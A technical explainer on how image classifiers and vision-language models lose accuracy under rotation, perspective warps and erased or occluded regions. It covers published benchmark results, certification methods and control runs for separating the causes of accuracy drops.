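The two figures together give a rough idea of how often a vulnerable image fails. If images mislabelled when upright stay mislabelled at every angle, the whole 8-point drop at a random angle comes from the 31% of images that start out correct and break at some other angle. Those images must then break at 26% of the angles on average, or about eight of the 31 angles. The average is higher if some of the images mislabelled when upright are labelled correctly at other angles. The same calculation gives 25% on CIFAR-10, although more than two thirds of all images break there.

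### Why the fooling angles are scattered

The angles that fool the model are often not just the steepest ones. Engstrom and colleagues charted 50 random ImageNet images, with one row per image and the misclassified angles in red. Many rows have several separate groups of red angles, with correctly classified angles between them.

A classifier's label depends on the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class:

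$$m(t) = z_{\text{correct}}(t) - \max_{j \neq \text{correct}} z_j(t).$$

The label is wrong wherever the margin $m(t)$ is negative. The margin fluctuates as the image turns because each angle resamples the pixels differently and moves edges to different places on the network's internal grid. The black corners also grow, and the strongest rival class can change. Where the margin is close to zero, small fluctuations are enough to switch the label back and forth, so an image can have more than one breaking angle in each direction. Averaging over thousands of images smooths out these changes.

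The same wobbles defeat gradient search, the usual tool for finding harmful changes. A gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift, works out which small adjustment would raise the model's loss fastest, makes that adjustment and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues allowed 200 steps and compared the result with simply keeping the worst of ten random draws. These figures are for rotation and shift together:

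| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| All 775 combinations | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On these two datasets, the gradient search did about as badly as a single random draw. It climbs to the nearest peak of the loss and stops there, even if the peak is too low to change the label. The method works well in attacks on individual pixels, where an ImageNet picture of the size used here has about 268,000 values to adjust. A rotation with a shift has only three, so the search has few ways around a low peak.

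If a share $q$ of the combinations fools the model on some image, at least one of ten random draws succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^{10}$. This probability is 89% for $q = 0.2$ but only 10% for $q = 0.01$, which explains why the full grid still finds many more failures. Testing rotation alone takes 31 runs per image, which is few enough that a tester has no reason to use a more sophisticated method.

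### What a network builds in and what it must learn

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. At each position $u$, a filter $w$ multiplies the pixels around that position by its weights and adds them up:

$$(w \star x)(u) = \sum_v w(v)\,x(u+v).$$

Since the weights are the same at every position in the image, moving the object moves the response by the same amount and changes nothing else. A network can therefore recognise an ear on the left after learning from ears on the right.

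The network has no such protection against rotation. Substituting a rotated image into the formula shows that rotating an image clockwise has the same effect as rotating every filter anticlockwise, except that the map of responses also rotates. This is exact for multiples of 90° and approximate at other angles. The network therefore processes a rotated image as if its filters were different from the ones it learned in training.

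A filter's response can weaken gradually as an image rotates. For a vertical-edge filter whose three columns hold −1, 0 and 1, applied to a smooth change from dark to bright, rotating the image by $t$ multiplies the response by $\cos t$. The response is 6% lower at 20°, 13% lower at 30° and zero at 90°. Later layers are more sensitive to rotation because they combine parts at particular distances and directions. If a filter responds to a second wheel 20 positions to the right of the first, a 30° turn puts that wheel 17 positions to the right and 10 above or below. Many networks merge neighbouring responses, which compensates for a displacement of one or two positions but not ten.

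Even the protection against shifts is incomplete, because most networks skip positions to save computing time and because a shift can push part of the object out of the frame. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, the ImageNet model got 60.42% of images right under all 25 shifts, 16 points below its clean accuracy, but the 31 rotations lowered its accuracy twice as much.

A vision transformer builds in less. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns the pixel values of patch $i$ into a list of numbers:

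$$z_i = E x_i + p_i.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the pixel values, $E$ is a learned table of weights that all patches share, and $p_i$ is a learned code for the patch's position. The attention layers then mix information between patches according to how well their lists match. Without the position codes, shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs, so attention by itself does not distinguish up from down. The network learns from its training images how to use the position codes to make that distinction. Each pixel in a patch also has its own weights in $E$, so turning the patch changes the result too.

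Both designs have to learn to handle rotation from the training images, and most of those are upright because people hold cameras level and cars rest on their wheels. If few training images show sideways dogs, training does little to correct the network's errors on such images. Training on rotated images can supply the missing examples, as Engstrom and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

In any small region, perspective distortion acts almost like a combination of rotating, stretching and slanting, but the combination differs from region to region, so no single set of rotated filters would undo it. However, ordinary photographs often show tables, walls and signs at a slant, so most classifiers have probably learned to handle moderate perspective even if their developers never added it to the training.

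### Recent networks with built-in orientation

Developers can also build robustness to rotation into the network itself, for example by using the same weights at several orientations. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) does this for VMamba, a recent alternative to the vision transformer. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 5,000 validation images, the original VMamba lost a lot of accuracy when the images were rotated. The modified version made the same predictions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and was more accurate than the original at the angles between.

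On upright images, one size of the modified network scored 88.70% with 17 million parameters, 0.38 points more than its ordinary counterpart with 50 million. That difference is 19 images out of 5,000 and may well be chance, but the result suggests that a network can be protected against quarter turns without losing accuracy on upright images.

*Quick ViTs* (2025) applies a similar idea to vision transformers, using the eight rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself. The variants that were fully invariant to these eight were also much more robust to images rotated by 45°, a rotation outside that set.

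Another option is to straighten the image before classifying it. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes FoCal, which looks for the version of an image that large pretrained models rate as most typical. An upside-down photo would ideally come out upright, and an unmodified classifier such as CLIP could then label it. If a product uses such a step, the sweep should include it, as with test-time averaging. The step can also rotate an image that was already upright, so accuracy at 0° needs checking too.

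### Vision-language models

The broadest recent test, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), covers vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. It includes 11 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, nine of which are in the main comparison. All 11 have downloadable weights, and the large commercial systems are not included.

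The benchmark has 49 types of perturbation. Forty-two have low, medium and high severity levels and seven are either on or off, which gives 133 settings. Every model gets the same altered images and unaltered questions. The questions are multiple-choice, with 869 from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder, exam-like questions with up to ten options.

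This test measures question answering, so its scores aren't directly comparable with classification accuracy. Without any picture, the nine models still answered about 41% of the MMBench questions and 24% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly. A model may therefore still answer a question correctly after it has stopped recognising the object. It may also answer wrongly because it misread a word or confused left and right, even though it would have named the object correctly.

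Four of the perturbations are close to the operations discussed here. Shear slides the rows of pixels sideways so that a square becomes a parallelogram, and the affine setting combines rotation with a change of scale. Saxena and colleagues publish no full set of scores for these four. They list the five most harmful perturbations for each model at each severity, and only rotation and the affine change appear there, always on MMMU-Pro:

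| Operation | Low | Medium | High | Listed drops on MMMU-Pro, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 5° | 15° | 30° | Low: 2.8 (InternVL3.5-8B), 1.5 (Molmo2-4B). Medium: 2.8 (InternVL3.5-14B), 2.5 (Molmo2-8B). High: 3.4 (Molmo2-8B) |
| Shear | 5° | 15° | 25° | None |
| Affine | 5° | 15° | 30° | Low: 2.8 (Qwen3-VL-30B) |
| Perspective | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | None |

These drops are small and uncertain. With so few questions, chance alone can easily move a score by two points. The largest drops are also more likely to come from settings where chance made the drop larger.

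The top-five lists for MMBench limit how large the missing score drops can be. None of the four operations is in the top five for any model at low or high severity, so each lowered the score by no more than the fifth entry did. A 5° rotation therefore lowered no model's score by more than 2.8 points, and a 30° rotation lowered none by more than 12.7. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the limit at 30° is 5.7 points. The same limits hold for shear, the affine change and perspective.

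Averaged over the nine models, turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points. Only three of the 42 graded perturbations lowered scores more at high severity, and none of them was a rotation, shear, affine or perspective transformation. Each of those four therefore lowered scores by at most 10.3 points.

#### The upside-down pictures

The vertical flip lowered accuracy even though it loses no pixels, needs no fill and involves no interpolation. It mirrors the image top to bottom, whereas a 180° rotation also swaps left and right. On MMBench, the vertical flip changed 12.4% of answers from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right, and a left-right flip lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. On MMMU-Pro, the vertical flip lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and the left-right flip by 3.6.

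Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are strongly biased toward the usual orientation of images. That is plausible, but a flip can also change the correct answer to a question while the answer key stays the same. For example, a left-right flip changes the answer to "What is to the left of the cup?" Both flips also mirror any writing in the picture. A tester could separate these effects by removing questions about positions and text and comparing the remaining drop with the original one.

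#### Visible severity and difficulty

Saxena and colleagues conclude, partly by comparing different perturbations, that visible severity is a poor predictor of difficulty. Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels as if through textured glass, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points at low severity, while a drastic darkening lowered them by 1.6 at high severity. But the two perturbations have separate severity scales, so their levels can't be compared as amounts of damage.

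Comparisons within one perturbation are more informative. In 30% of the series on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, the drop shrank at some point as severity increased. Saxena and colleagues rule out sampling variance because they fixed the random seeds. Fixed seeds make the result repeatable, but the questions are still a sample, and another 869 questions would give somewhat different drops.

Chance could account for much of the pattern. If a perturbation has no effect, its three drops are random noise and increase with severity only one time in six. In about a quarter of the MMBench series, the drop was one point or less even at high severity. These series alone could produce violations in about 21% of all series, or two thirds of the number observed. For MMMU-Pro, the same estimate is 41% of series, compared with 56% observed. Ties would lower both estimates a little.

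Glass blur is an exception because it lowered scores less as severity increased. For the InternVL models, the average drop on MMBench was 9.8 points at low severity, then 8.3 and 7.1 at the higher levels. The Qwen models show the same order. Higher severity increases the amount of smoothing, which may also soften the scrambled pixels.

The broader conclusion that these models are "spatially fragile" rests mainly on other operations. Elastic distortion, which bends the picture in irregular waves, lowered scores by 23 to 29 points at high severity on MMBench, and enlarging the picture lowered them by up to 34. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disturb the contents of the patches that a vision transformer takes as input, but they did not test this. If they are right, a wavy distortion would do more harm than rotating the whole picture, which keeps neighbouring pixels together.

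### Vision foundation models

Many current classifiers consist of a large pretrained network and a small part that picks the label. The pretrained network, or foundation model, turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six of these networks from two families, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, under nine perturbations. Rotation and perspective distortion are not among the nine. The only geometric change is elastic distortion:

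| Classifier | Dataset | Clean | Elastic distortion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, compared with class names | ImageNet | 68.4% | 63.5% | 4.9 |
| DINOv2 with a trained final layer | ImageNet | 86.6% | 85.0% | 1.6 |
| CLIP, compared with class names | Food101 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 4.8 |
| DINOv2 with a trained final layer | Food101 | 94.1% | 89.6% | 4.5 |

(Food101 is a collection of food photographs.) Each figure for altered images is an average over five strengths, so the drop at the highest strength could be much larger. It is also unclear why DINOv2 did better on ImageNet, because the two classifiers differ in pretraining, size and how they choose the label. The drops from elastic warping are much smaller than those in VLM-RobustBench, but the strengths and tasks also differ, so the comparison does not show which models are more robust.

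The most useful part of the study for a rotation test is a measure that needs no labels. Liu and colleagues compute the embeddings of all altered versions of an image and find the smallest ball that contains them:

$$r = \min_c \max_k \left\| f(P(x,k)) - c \right\|.$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is the image at strength $k$, $f$ gives its embedding and $c$ is the centre of the ball. A radius of 0 means that the alterations did not change the embedding. Across the nine perturbations, the average radius correlated at about 0.9 with the drop in accuracy. Five evenly spaced strengths were nearly enough to estimate the radius.

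A tester with unlabelled photos could compute the same radius for a set of angles and use it to find the images that rotation affects most. Whether the radius predicts accuracy equally well for rotation is untested. By this measure, CLIP's transformers were more robust than its convolutional networks of similar size. Larger CLIP networks were mostly less robust than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 network was more robust than the smaller one.

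### Perspective distortion on its own

There is little evidence on perspective distortion alone. *Möbius Transform for Mitigating Perspective Distortions in Representation Learning* (2024) introduces ImageNet-PD, a perspective distortion test set made by altering ImageNet's validation images to look as if seen from the left, right, top or bottom. The empty area is filled with either black or pixels from the image's edge, which gives eight versions. Accuracy dropped significantly for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

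The eight versions of ImageNet-PD differ in direction and fill, so they can't be used to measure how accuracy changes with the severity of the distortion. ImageNet-PD was made with a Möbius transform, which can bend straight lines into arcs, while torchvision's perspective warp uses a homography, which keeps them straight. A network's accuracy may therefore drop by a different amount on ImageNet-PD than on the same pictures warped with torchvision.

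In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tested 24 transformations of ImageNet images, including perspective distortion, and kept the worst of 50 random draws for each image. The accuracy of their ResNet-50, trained only on unaltered images, fell from 68.4% to an average of 21.4% across the transformations. They found that perspective and affine changes were generally more harmful than the other geometric ones, though this ranking depends on the range they chose for each transformation.

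The group averages printed for ImageNet in the same work were probably swapped with those for a smaller, ten-class dataset. If so, the average for geometric changes on ImageNet should be 21.0%, not the printed 37.2%. Weighting the five printed ImageNet averages by the number of transformations in each group gives 34%, which contradicts the reported overall average of 21.4%. The averages printed for the ten-class dataset give exactly 21.4%.

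*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested CLIP on pictures of real objects from different viewpoints. Accuracy fell sharply at unusual viewpoints and even more at accidental ones, where a small camera movement would greatly change the object's appearance. From directly above, for example, a chair's seat hides its legs. Warping a flat picture cannot hide the legs or reveal the underside. These results support testing real viewpoints, but they don't provide the missing curve for perspective distortion.

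None of the results above separates the effects of slant and size, so a tester who needs that curve for a current classifier will have to measure it, including the control run for size.

### Guarantees for a whole range of angles

A sweep in 2° steps says nothing certain about 13°, whereas certification aims to prove that the label of a given image stays the same at every angle in a range. One method works out the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take anywhere in the range, then calculates how far these values could move the scores. If the correct class still wins in the least favourable case, no angle in the range can change the label. The calculation has to allow for combinations of pixel values that no real rotation produces, so it often fails to prove that an image is safe when it is. Splitting the range into narrower pieces helps, but each piece needs its own calculation.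 Another method, randomized smoothing, replaces the classifier with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. Its guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and applies to the vote, so the product must use the vote as well, at the cost of many runs for every picture. For the same classifier, images and range, the results bracket the true worst case:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true worst-case accuracy} \le \text{accuracy over a grid of angles}.$$

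The 44.98% for ImageNet is therefore an upper limit, and testing angles between the 31 could lower it. Sehwag and colleagues describe provable methods as mostly limited to a few geometric transformations. A proof also covers only the interpolation and fill used in its calculation and the specific images tested, so it does not extend to new photos. A fine sweep is enough for most products, and certification is worthwhile mainly where a single wrong label could do serious harm.

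## Results for images with missing regions

An erasing test can show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. If accuracy falls only when one small part of the object is erased, the classifier depends on that part, whereas a slight drop wherever the hole is means that it uses evidence from all over the image. Dependence on one small part is a problem in use because a thumb or a sticker can easily hide that part. The usual score, an average over random positions, doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

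### How the average hides a weak spot

Suppose a dog fills 20% of a square picture, and its head is a square near the middle that covers 4%. The test erases one square, covering 20% of the picture, at a random position. If the picture has side 1, the erased square side $a$ and the head side $b$, the share of positions that hide the whole head is

$$\left(\frac{a-b}{1-a}\right)^2.$$

With $a = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.447$ and $b = 0.2$, the square covers the whole dog in 20% of positions. In the others, it covers only part of the dog or only background.

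Classifier A recognises dogs by their heads. Classifier B is less accurate on unaltered pictures, but it also uses the legs, coat and tail.

| Accuracy | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 90% | 75% |
| Erased square misses the head or hides part of it | 90% | 75% |
| Erased square hides the whole head | 10% | 70% |
| Average over random positions | 74% | 74% |

Classifiers A and B have the same average accuracy, although A fails almost completely when the head is hidden and B is barely affected. If a smaller square covers 10% of the picture, only 3% of positions hide the whole head, so A's average rises to 88% even though it depends on the head as much as before.

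If the tester saved the position of every rectangle and the objects have been outlined, the tester can check whether the classifier's errors depend on what the rectangle hid without running the test again. Grouping the results by how much of the object was hidden is often enough. Detecting a dependence on the head in particular also requires outlines of the heads.

### Three designs for the same missing area

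A tester can remove 20% of a picture in several ways, and each answers a different question:

| Design | Question |
|---|---|
| One rectangle at a random position | How accurate is the classifier when something blocks an arbitrary part of the view? |
| Many small patches scattered over the image | Can the classifier recognise an object from fragments? |
| One rectangle on the object, or on the region the classifier relies on most | Does the classifier still work without that part? |

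Scattered patches almost never hide a whole part of the object. In a 14-by-14 grid, the dog occupies about 39 of the 196 patches and its head occupies eight. Removing 39 patches at random hides 20% of the dog on average, and usually between 14% and 26%. The chance of removing all eight head patches is about one in 760,000, compared with one in five for the single square. Classifier A would probably do well on this test, because some of the head nearly always remains visible.

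Scattered patches also add more artificial edges. In a 224-pixel image, their combined outline is nearly five times as long as that of one square with the same total area. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from the edges as well as from the missing content.

To place a rectangle on the region that the classifier relies on most, the tester has to find that region. The simplest way is to slide a rectangle over the picture and record where the score of the correct class falls most. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, start from another method, RISE, which applies many random masks. If $B_i(\lambda)$ is 1 when mask $i$ leaves pixel $\lambda$ visible and 0 when it doesn't, the importance of the pixel is

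$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[B]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot B_i)\,B_i(\lambda),$$

where $f$ is the score of the class in question, $x \odot B_i$ is the masked image and $\mathbb{E}[B]$ is the average share of the image that stays visible. A pixel gets a high value if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. RISE can also highlight an object in front of the main one if the classifier has a class for it, so Lee and colleagues subtract the score from a copy of the classifier with the weights of its last layer reversed.

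Any search for the most damaging position of the erased rectangle will find one for every classifier, including those that use the whole image. The result therefore needs a comparison, such as the effect of erasing an equally large rectangle from the background of the same image.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

The best-known result on missing regions comes from Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and set randomly chosen patches to zero. With half of the patches removed, DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, labelled 70% of the images correctly. ResNet50, a convolutional network with 23 million parameters, labelled 0.1% correctly, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-B, a larger transformer,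 labelled 37% correctly with 90% of the patches removed.

The transformers also did better when the missing patches came only from the foreground or only from the background. Naseer and colleagues located the foreground with DINO, a separate transformer trained without labels. The test therefore measures the effect of losing what DINO identifies as the object, which may differ from the region the tested classifier relies on. Severity also doesn't correspond to the area removed, since 10% of the pixels can hold half of the foreground information.

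Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to attention. Attention weights depend on the contents of the patches, so an empty patch can receive a weight close to zero, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, including to black squares. The measurements fit this explanation. In the later layers of DeiT-B, attention concentrated on the visible patches. When half of the patches were removed, DeiT-B's internal summary of an image had a correlation of 0.77 with its summary of the intact image, compared with 0.13 for ResNet50.

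But the test suited the transformers in one respect. The black squares coincided with the patches these transformers divide an image into, so every patch was either intact or uniformly black. Anyone who repeats the test could easily check the effect of this by shifting the squares eight pixels, which would put an edge through many of the patches. The networks also differed in training, since vision transformers usually train on heavily altered images.

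The gap with transformers is smaller for newer convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues note that the 2021 comparison used older designs, and cite later work in which newer ones handled missing patches much better than ResNet50. The newer networks still did worse than transformers when a large part of the image was missing.

Lee and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they replaced patches with pieces of another photograph. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer of the same size and similar clean accuracy. ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy, and the gap widened as they replaced more patches. This result is more convincing than the one from 2021 because the networks were better matched. However, the perturbation stops being label-preserving once more than half of the patches come from the other photograph, because that photograph's label is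 then arguably the better answer.

ConvNeXt caught up with Swin after training on images mixed in this way, while Swin gained little from the same training. The gap between them therefore depends on training as well as architecture. A tester choosing between two current models should test both, because architecture alone doesn't reliably predict which will handle missing regions better.

### When the fill misleads the classifier

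A score of 0.1% with half of the picture still visible is hard to explain by lost information alone. Software can't simply remove pixels from an image, so people black them out. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that these black areas can themselves bias the result. For example, a photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword puzzle, which is one of ImageNet's classes.

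Jain and colleagues argue that transformers allow a more natural way to leave out part of an image. A transformer receives the image as a list of patches, so a tester can delete some without filling the gap, whereas an ordinary convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. Deleting patches makes it easier to find out what a transformer relies on, but it doesn't simulate a partly hidden object, because a camera would record whatever is in front of it.

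*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that covering a region with a fixed colour does not necessarily remove information, because the classifier may respond to the pattern of the mask. Removing pixels at random can confuse a model more than removing them in an orderly way. The textbook suggests blurring the region or inpainting it (filling it with plausible content), but notes that there is no agreement on the best method.

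Blurring and inpainting both have drawbacks in a severity test. Blurring leaves the colours and rough shape of the hidden part, so the classifier may still recognise it. An inpainting program may redraw a missing head or add an object that was never there. Neither problem is serious if the tester looks at a sample of the pictures, but both make the erased area a less exact measure of severity.

Looking at the wrong labels is a quick way to check whether the errors come from the fill or from missing evidence. If most of the errors at a high severity fall on a few unrelated classes, the classifier is probably responding to the fill. If it labels a dog whose head has been erased as a sheep or a fox, missing evidence is the more likely cause.

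### Training for missing pixels

A classifier can learn to cope with images that are missing most of their pixels. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, April 2026) reports results on ImageNet-100 with 75% and 90% of the pixels set to zero. The method uses two copies of the same pretrained transformer, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and receives the intact image, while the student receives the masked image and learns to reproduce the teacher's summary of the whole image, description of each patch and pattern of attention. The student then learns to classify images from labelled, masked examples.

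The comparison included a transformer that only had the second kind of training, and a convolutional ResNet-101 from CLIP that had learned to match its own output on intact images:

| Classifier | 75% of pixels missing | 90% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on labels only | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| Transformer, trained with a teacher | 85.4% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-101, trained with a teacher | 86.3% | 83.9% |

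The convolutional network came first at both levels, which shows that convolutional networks can recognise objects with most pixels missing if they have trained for it. It was pretrained on far more images, so the result doesn't show that convolutional networks are better at the task.

Alexis and colleagues also tested the two transformers with more than 90% of the pixels missing, without training them further. Both became less accurate, but the one trained with a teacher stayed ahead, so its advantage was not limited to the level used in training. Both transformers still had high training exposure because they had learned from the same kind of mask.

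These percentages are not comparable with those for missing patches, because the masks remove single pixels all over the image. A 16-by-16 patch keeps about 26 of its 256 pixels on average, and the whole 224-by-224 image keeps about 5,000, as many as a 71-by-71 image contains. The classifier still receives a coarse, speckled version of the entire object, including its head, so the test is more like adding heavy noise than blocking part of the view.

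### Vision-language models

VLM-RobustBench also applied three kinds of mask. As with rotation, drops are available only where a mask is among a model's five worst perturbations at that severity:

| Mask | Low | Medium | High | Listed drops on MMBench, in points | Listed drops on MMMU-Pro, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | High: 5.7 to 9.0 (three models) | Low: 1.2 (one model). High: 5.6 (one model) |
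| Random block | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Low: 1.2 (two models) | Medium: 4.9 (one model) |
| Grid | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Low: 1.1 to 2.8 (five models) | Low: 1.2 to 4.3 (five models). Medium: 2.5 and 4.9 (two models). High: 7.4 (one model) |

The centre mask caused the largest listed drop on MMBench, 9.0 points for Molmo2-4B. The random block isn't on the list, so it lowered the same model's score by at most 7.8 points at high severity. This fits the expectation that the middle of a picture matters most, but the centre mask may also hide more of the picture. The random block covers 25%, while the centre mask covers 50% if its 0.5 setting refers to area and 25% if it refers to side length.

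On both benchmarks, the mildest grid was among the five worst low-severity perturbations for five of the nine models. A grid cuts through everything in the picture, including printed words and diagrams, which may explain the larger drops on MMMU-Pro's exam-like questions. These drops are still small, since a loss of 3.7 points on MMMU-Pro is about 20 questions out of 532.

Saxena and colleagues also compare each model's errors under the masks with those of Gemma-3-12B, the least accurate model on unaltered MMBench pictures. Qwen3-VL-30B made 65% as many errors as Gemma, averaged over the three masks, and 63% as many on unaltered pictures, so the masks increased both models' errors by a similar factor. For Molmo2-4B, the figure rose from 78% on unaltered pictures to 86% under the masks, so the masks increased its errors by a larger factor than Gemma's. A model can therefore have a low relative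 error under masks mostly because it is accurate on unaltered pictures.

A mask can also hide the object a question is about, such as a cup whose colour the model has to name, so some of these errors may be due to missing information rather than a weakness in the model.

### Grey rectangles and real objects

Lee and colleagues call missing patches a poor approximation of real obstruction because an obstructing object has its own texture and outline, and often its own class. A grey rectangle mostly removes evidence, while a skateboard in front of a dog also adds evidence for something else. The group tested the same families of networks with missing patches, replaced patches and obstructing objects.

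One test used ImageNet validation images with cut-out objects pasted onto them. The cut-outs were two examples each of 14 kinds of object, such as drones, popcorn and graduation caps. None of these is an ImageNet class, so the original label was still the only correct one on the list. Another test used photographs of more than 40 real objects on a table, such as cups and hammers. Each object was photographed once alone and once at each of 12 steps as a painted wooden block or piece of cardboard was moved across the view.

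The results for a small ConvNeXt, with and without training on mixed patches, were:

| Test images | Counted as correct | Ordinary training | Training on mixed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ImageNet | First guess | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet with pasted objects | First guess | 47.6% | 48.9% |
| Photographed obstructions | Any of five guesses | 40.4% | 42.6% |

The pasted objects covered only 10% to 30% of the image, yet accuracy fell by 34.5 points. DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy with half of the image patches black, but it is a different network and the black patches were scattered. A classifier can apparently do badly when an object is moderately obstructed, even if it does well on a test with missing patches.

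Training on mixed patches let ConvNeXt match Swin on images with replaced patches, but raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points on images with pasted objects. An improvement on an artificial test may therefore be much smaller with real obstructions. The 2.2-point gain on the photographs is about 11 pictures out of roughly 500, and since each object appears in 12 of them, the gain could easily be due to chance.

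The 40.4% on photographs is not a drop in accuracy. The right baseline is the picture of each object alone, because the setting, a brown table in front of a plain wall, may itself have made the objects harder to recognise. A tester can also use the 12 steps to plot accuracy against the position of the block and see where the block lowers accuracy most. However, a plain red or blue square is a simple obstruction, closer to an erased rectangle than to a hand or a branch.

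None of these scores isolates the effect of the covering object's texture and meaning, because the tests differ in the area hidden, its position and the photographs. A tester can isolate it with cut-outs of objects that are common in the product's own pictures, such as fingers or price tags. The tester pastes each cut-out onto two copies of each test image at the same position and size, unchanged in one copy and filled with grey in the other. If accuracy is the same for both sets of copies, grey shapes are an adequate substitute for those objects. If it's lower with the real texture, the erasing curve overstates accuracy for images partly covered by those objects.

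### When a hole changes the question

For some tasks, a covered region may itself count as evidence about the right answer. In *Beyond Semantic Priors* (March 2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues tested a detector for deepfakes, which are faked or manipulated pictures, under blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and block-wise distortion, which covers parts of the image. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture. On average, the detector's AUC fell more slowly than its rivals' as the distortions became more severe. The exception was block-wise distortion, for which the researchers report higher sensitivity without making clear whether they mean higher than for the other distortions or higher than in the rival detectors.

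The researchers attribute the detector's sensitivity to missing regions to its use of CLIP. They think CLIP relies on an image making sense as a whole, and that a covered face is ambiguous in a way that resembles manipulation. They therefore consider the sensitivity reasonable for a deepfake detector. Their explanation is plausible, but their robustness analysis includes no experiment to test it.

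The fall in AUC isn't enough to support the explanation, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the blocks made real and fake pictures look more suspicious by the same amount, AUC would stay the same. Real pictures must therefore have come to look more suspicious relative to the fakes, but that could also happen if the blocks hid traces of forgery and made the fakes look more genuine. A tester can tell which happened by comparing the scores of real pictures with and without blocks, then doing the same for the fakes.

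## Checking what a drop or a flat curve is due to

If rotating the pictures by 20° lowers accuracy from 80% to 66%, the classifier may be bad at recognising tilted objects, but black corners, blur from resampling or labels that no longer fit the pictures could explain part of the fall. A flat curve is ambiguous too, because the developers may have trained the classifier on the same operation. A control run changes one suspected cause and keeps the rest of the test the same.

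### Fill

To measure the effect of black corners, the tester puts the corners of a rotated picture on an upright one. The code rotates an all-white mask with the same settings as the picture, then blackens the upright picture wherever the rotated mask is black. An invented test at 20° gives:

| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80% |
| Upright, with black corners | 76% |
| Rotated, with black corners | 66% |

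The corners alone cause a 4-point drop, out of 14 in total. The tilt alone could cause a drop of more or less than 10 points, because the two changes can affect the same image. Suppose the correct class leads the next-highest class by a margin of 3, and the corners and the tilt each reduce the margin by 2. The classifier still gets the image right under either change alone, but gets it wrong under both together. It gets an image with a margin of 1 wrong under either change alone, so adding the two separate losses counts that image twice.

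Testing the classifier on rotated pictures without black corners shows how much the effects of the corners and the tilt depend on each other. If accuracy on these pictures is 72%, compared with 66% on rotated pictures with corners, 80% on upright pictures and 76% on upright pictures with corners added, then the corners lower accuracy by 4 points on upright pictures and 6 on rotated ones. The tilt lowers it by 8 points without the corners and 10 with them. The tester should report these ranges instead of a single figure for each cause.

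There are several ways to rotate a picture without introducing black corners. One is to fill them with mirrored pixels from the picture's edge. Another is to crop them away, as in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026), where networks learn to estimate how far a picture has turned and could otherwise read the angle off the black borders. In a square picture turned by $t$, the largest upright square without fill has a side of

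$$\frac{1}{\sin t + \cos t}$$

times the original, which is 78% at 20° and 71% at 45°. If the crop changes with the angle, so does the size of the objects after resizing. The central square with a side of about 70% is free of fill at every angle, so a tester can use it throughout, including at 0°.

The certification method *TSS* (2020) keeps the fill constant instead, by blackening everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, which is 21.5% of a square picture at every angle. The blackening may lower accuracy at 0°, but a further fall at 20° can't come from a change in the fill. For drawings and scanned text, matching the fill to the background can be enough. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) uses white fill, which blends in with images of written characters but is plainly visible in another of its datasets. Its main analysis avoids the problem by using only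 quarter turns.

The colour of the fill can favour a particular class. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), smooth borders of a suitable colour raised a network's score for "aeroplane", while borders of random noise lowered it. A classifier that responds this way might do well on rotated aeroplanes and badly on rotated birds because of the borders. Running the corner control with several fills would reveal this. If accuracy is the same with black, grey and blue corners, the 4-point loss probably comes from losing the parts of the image that the corners cover.

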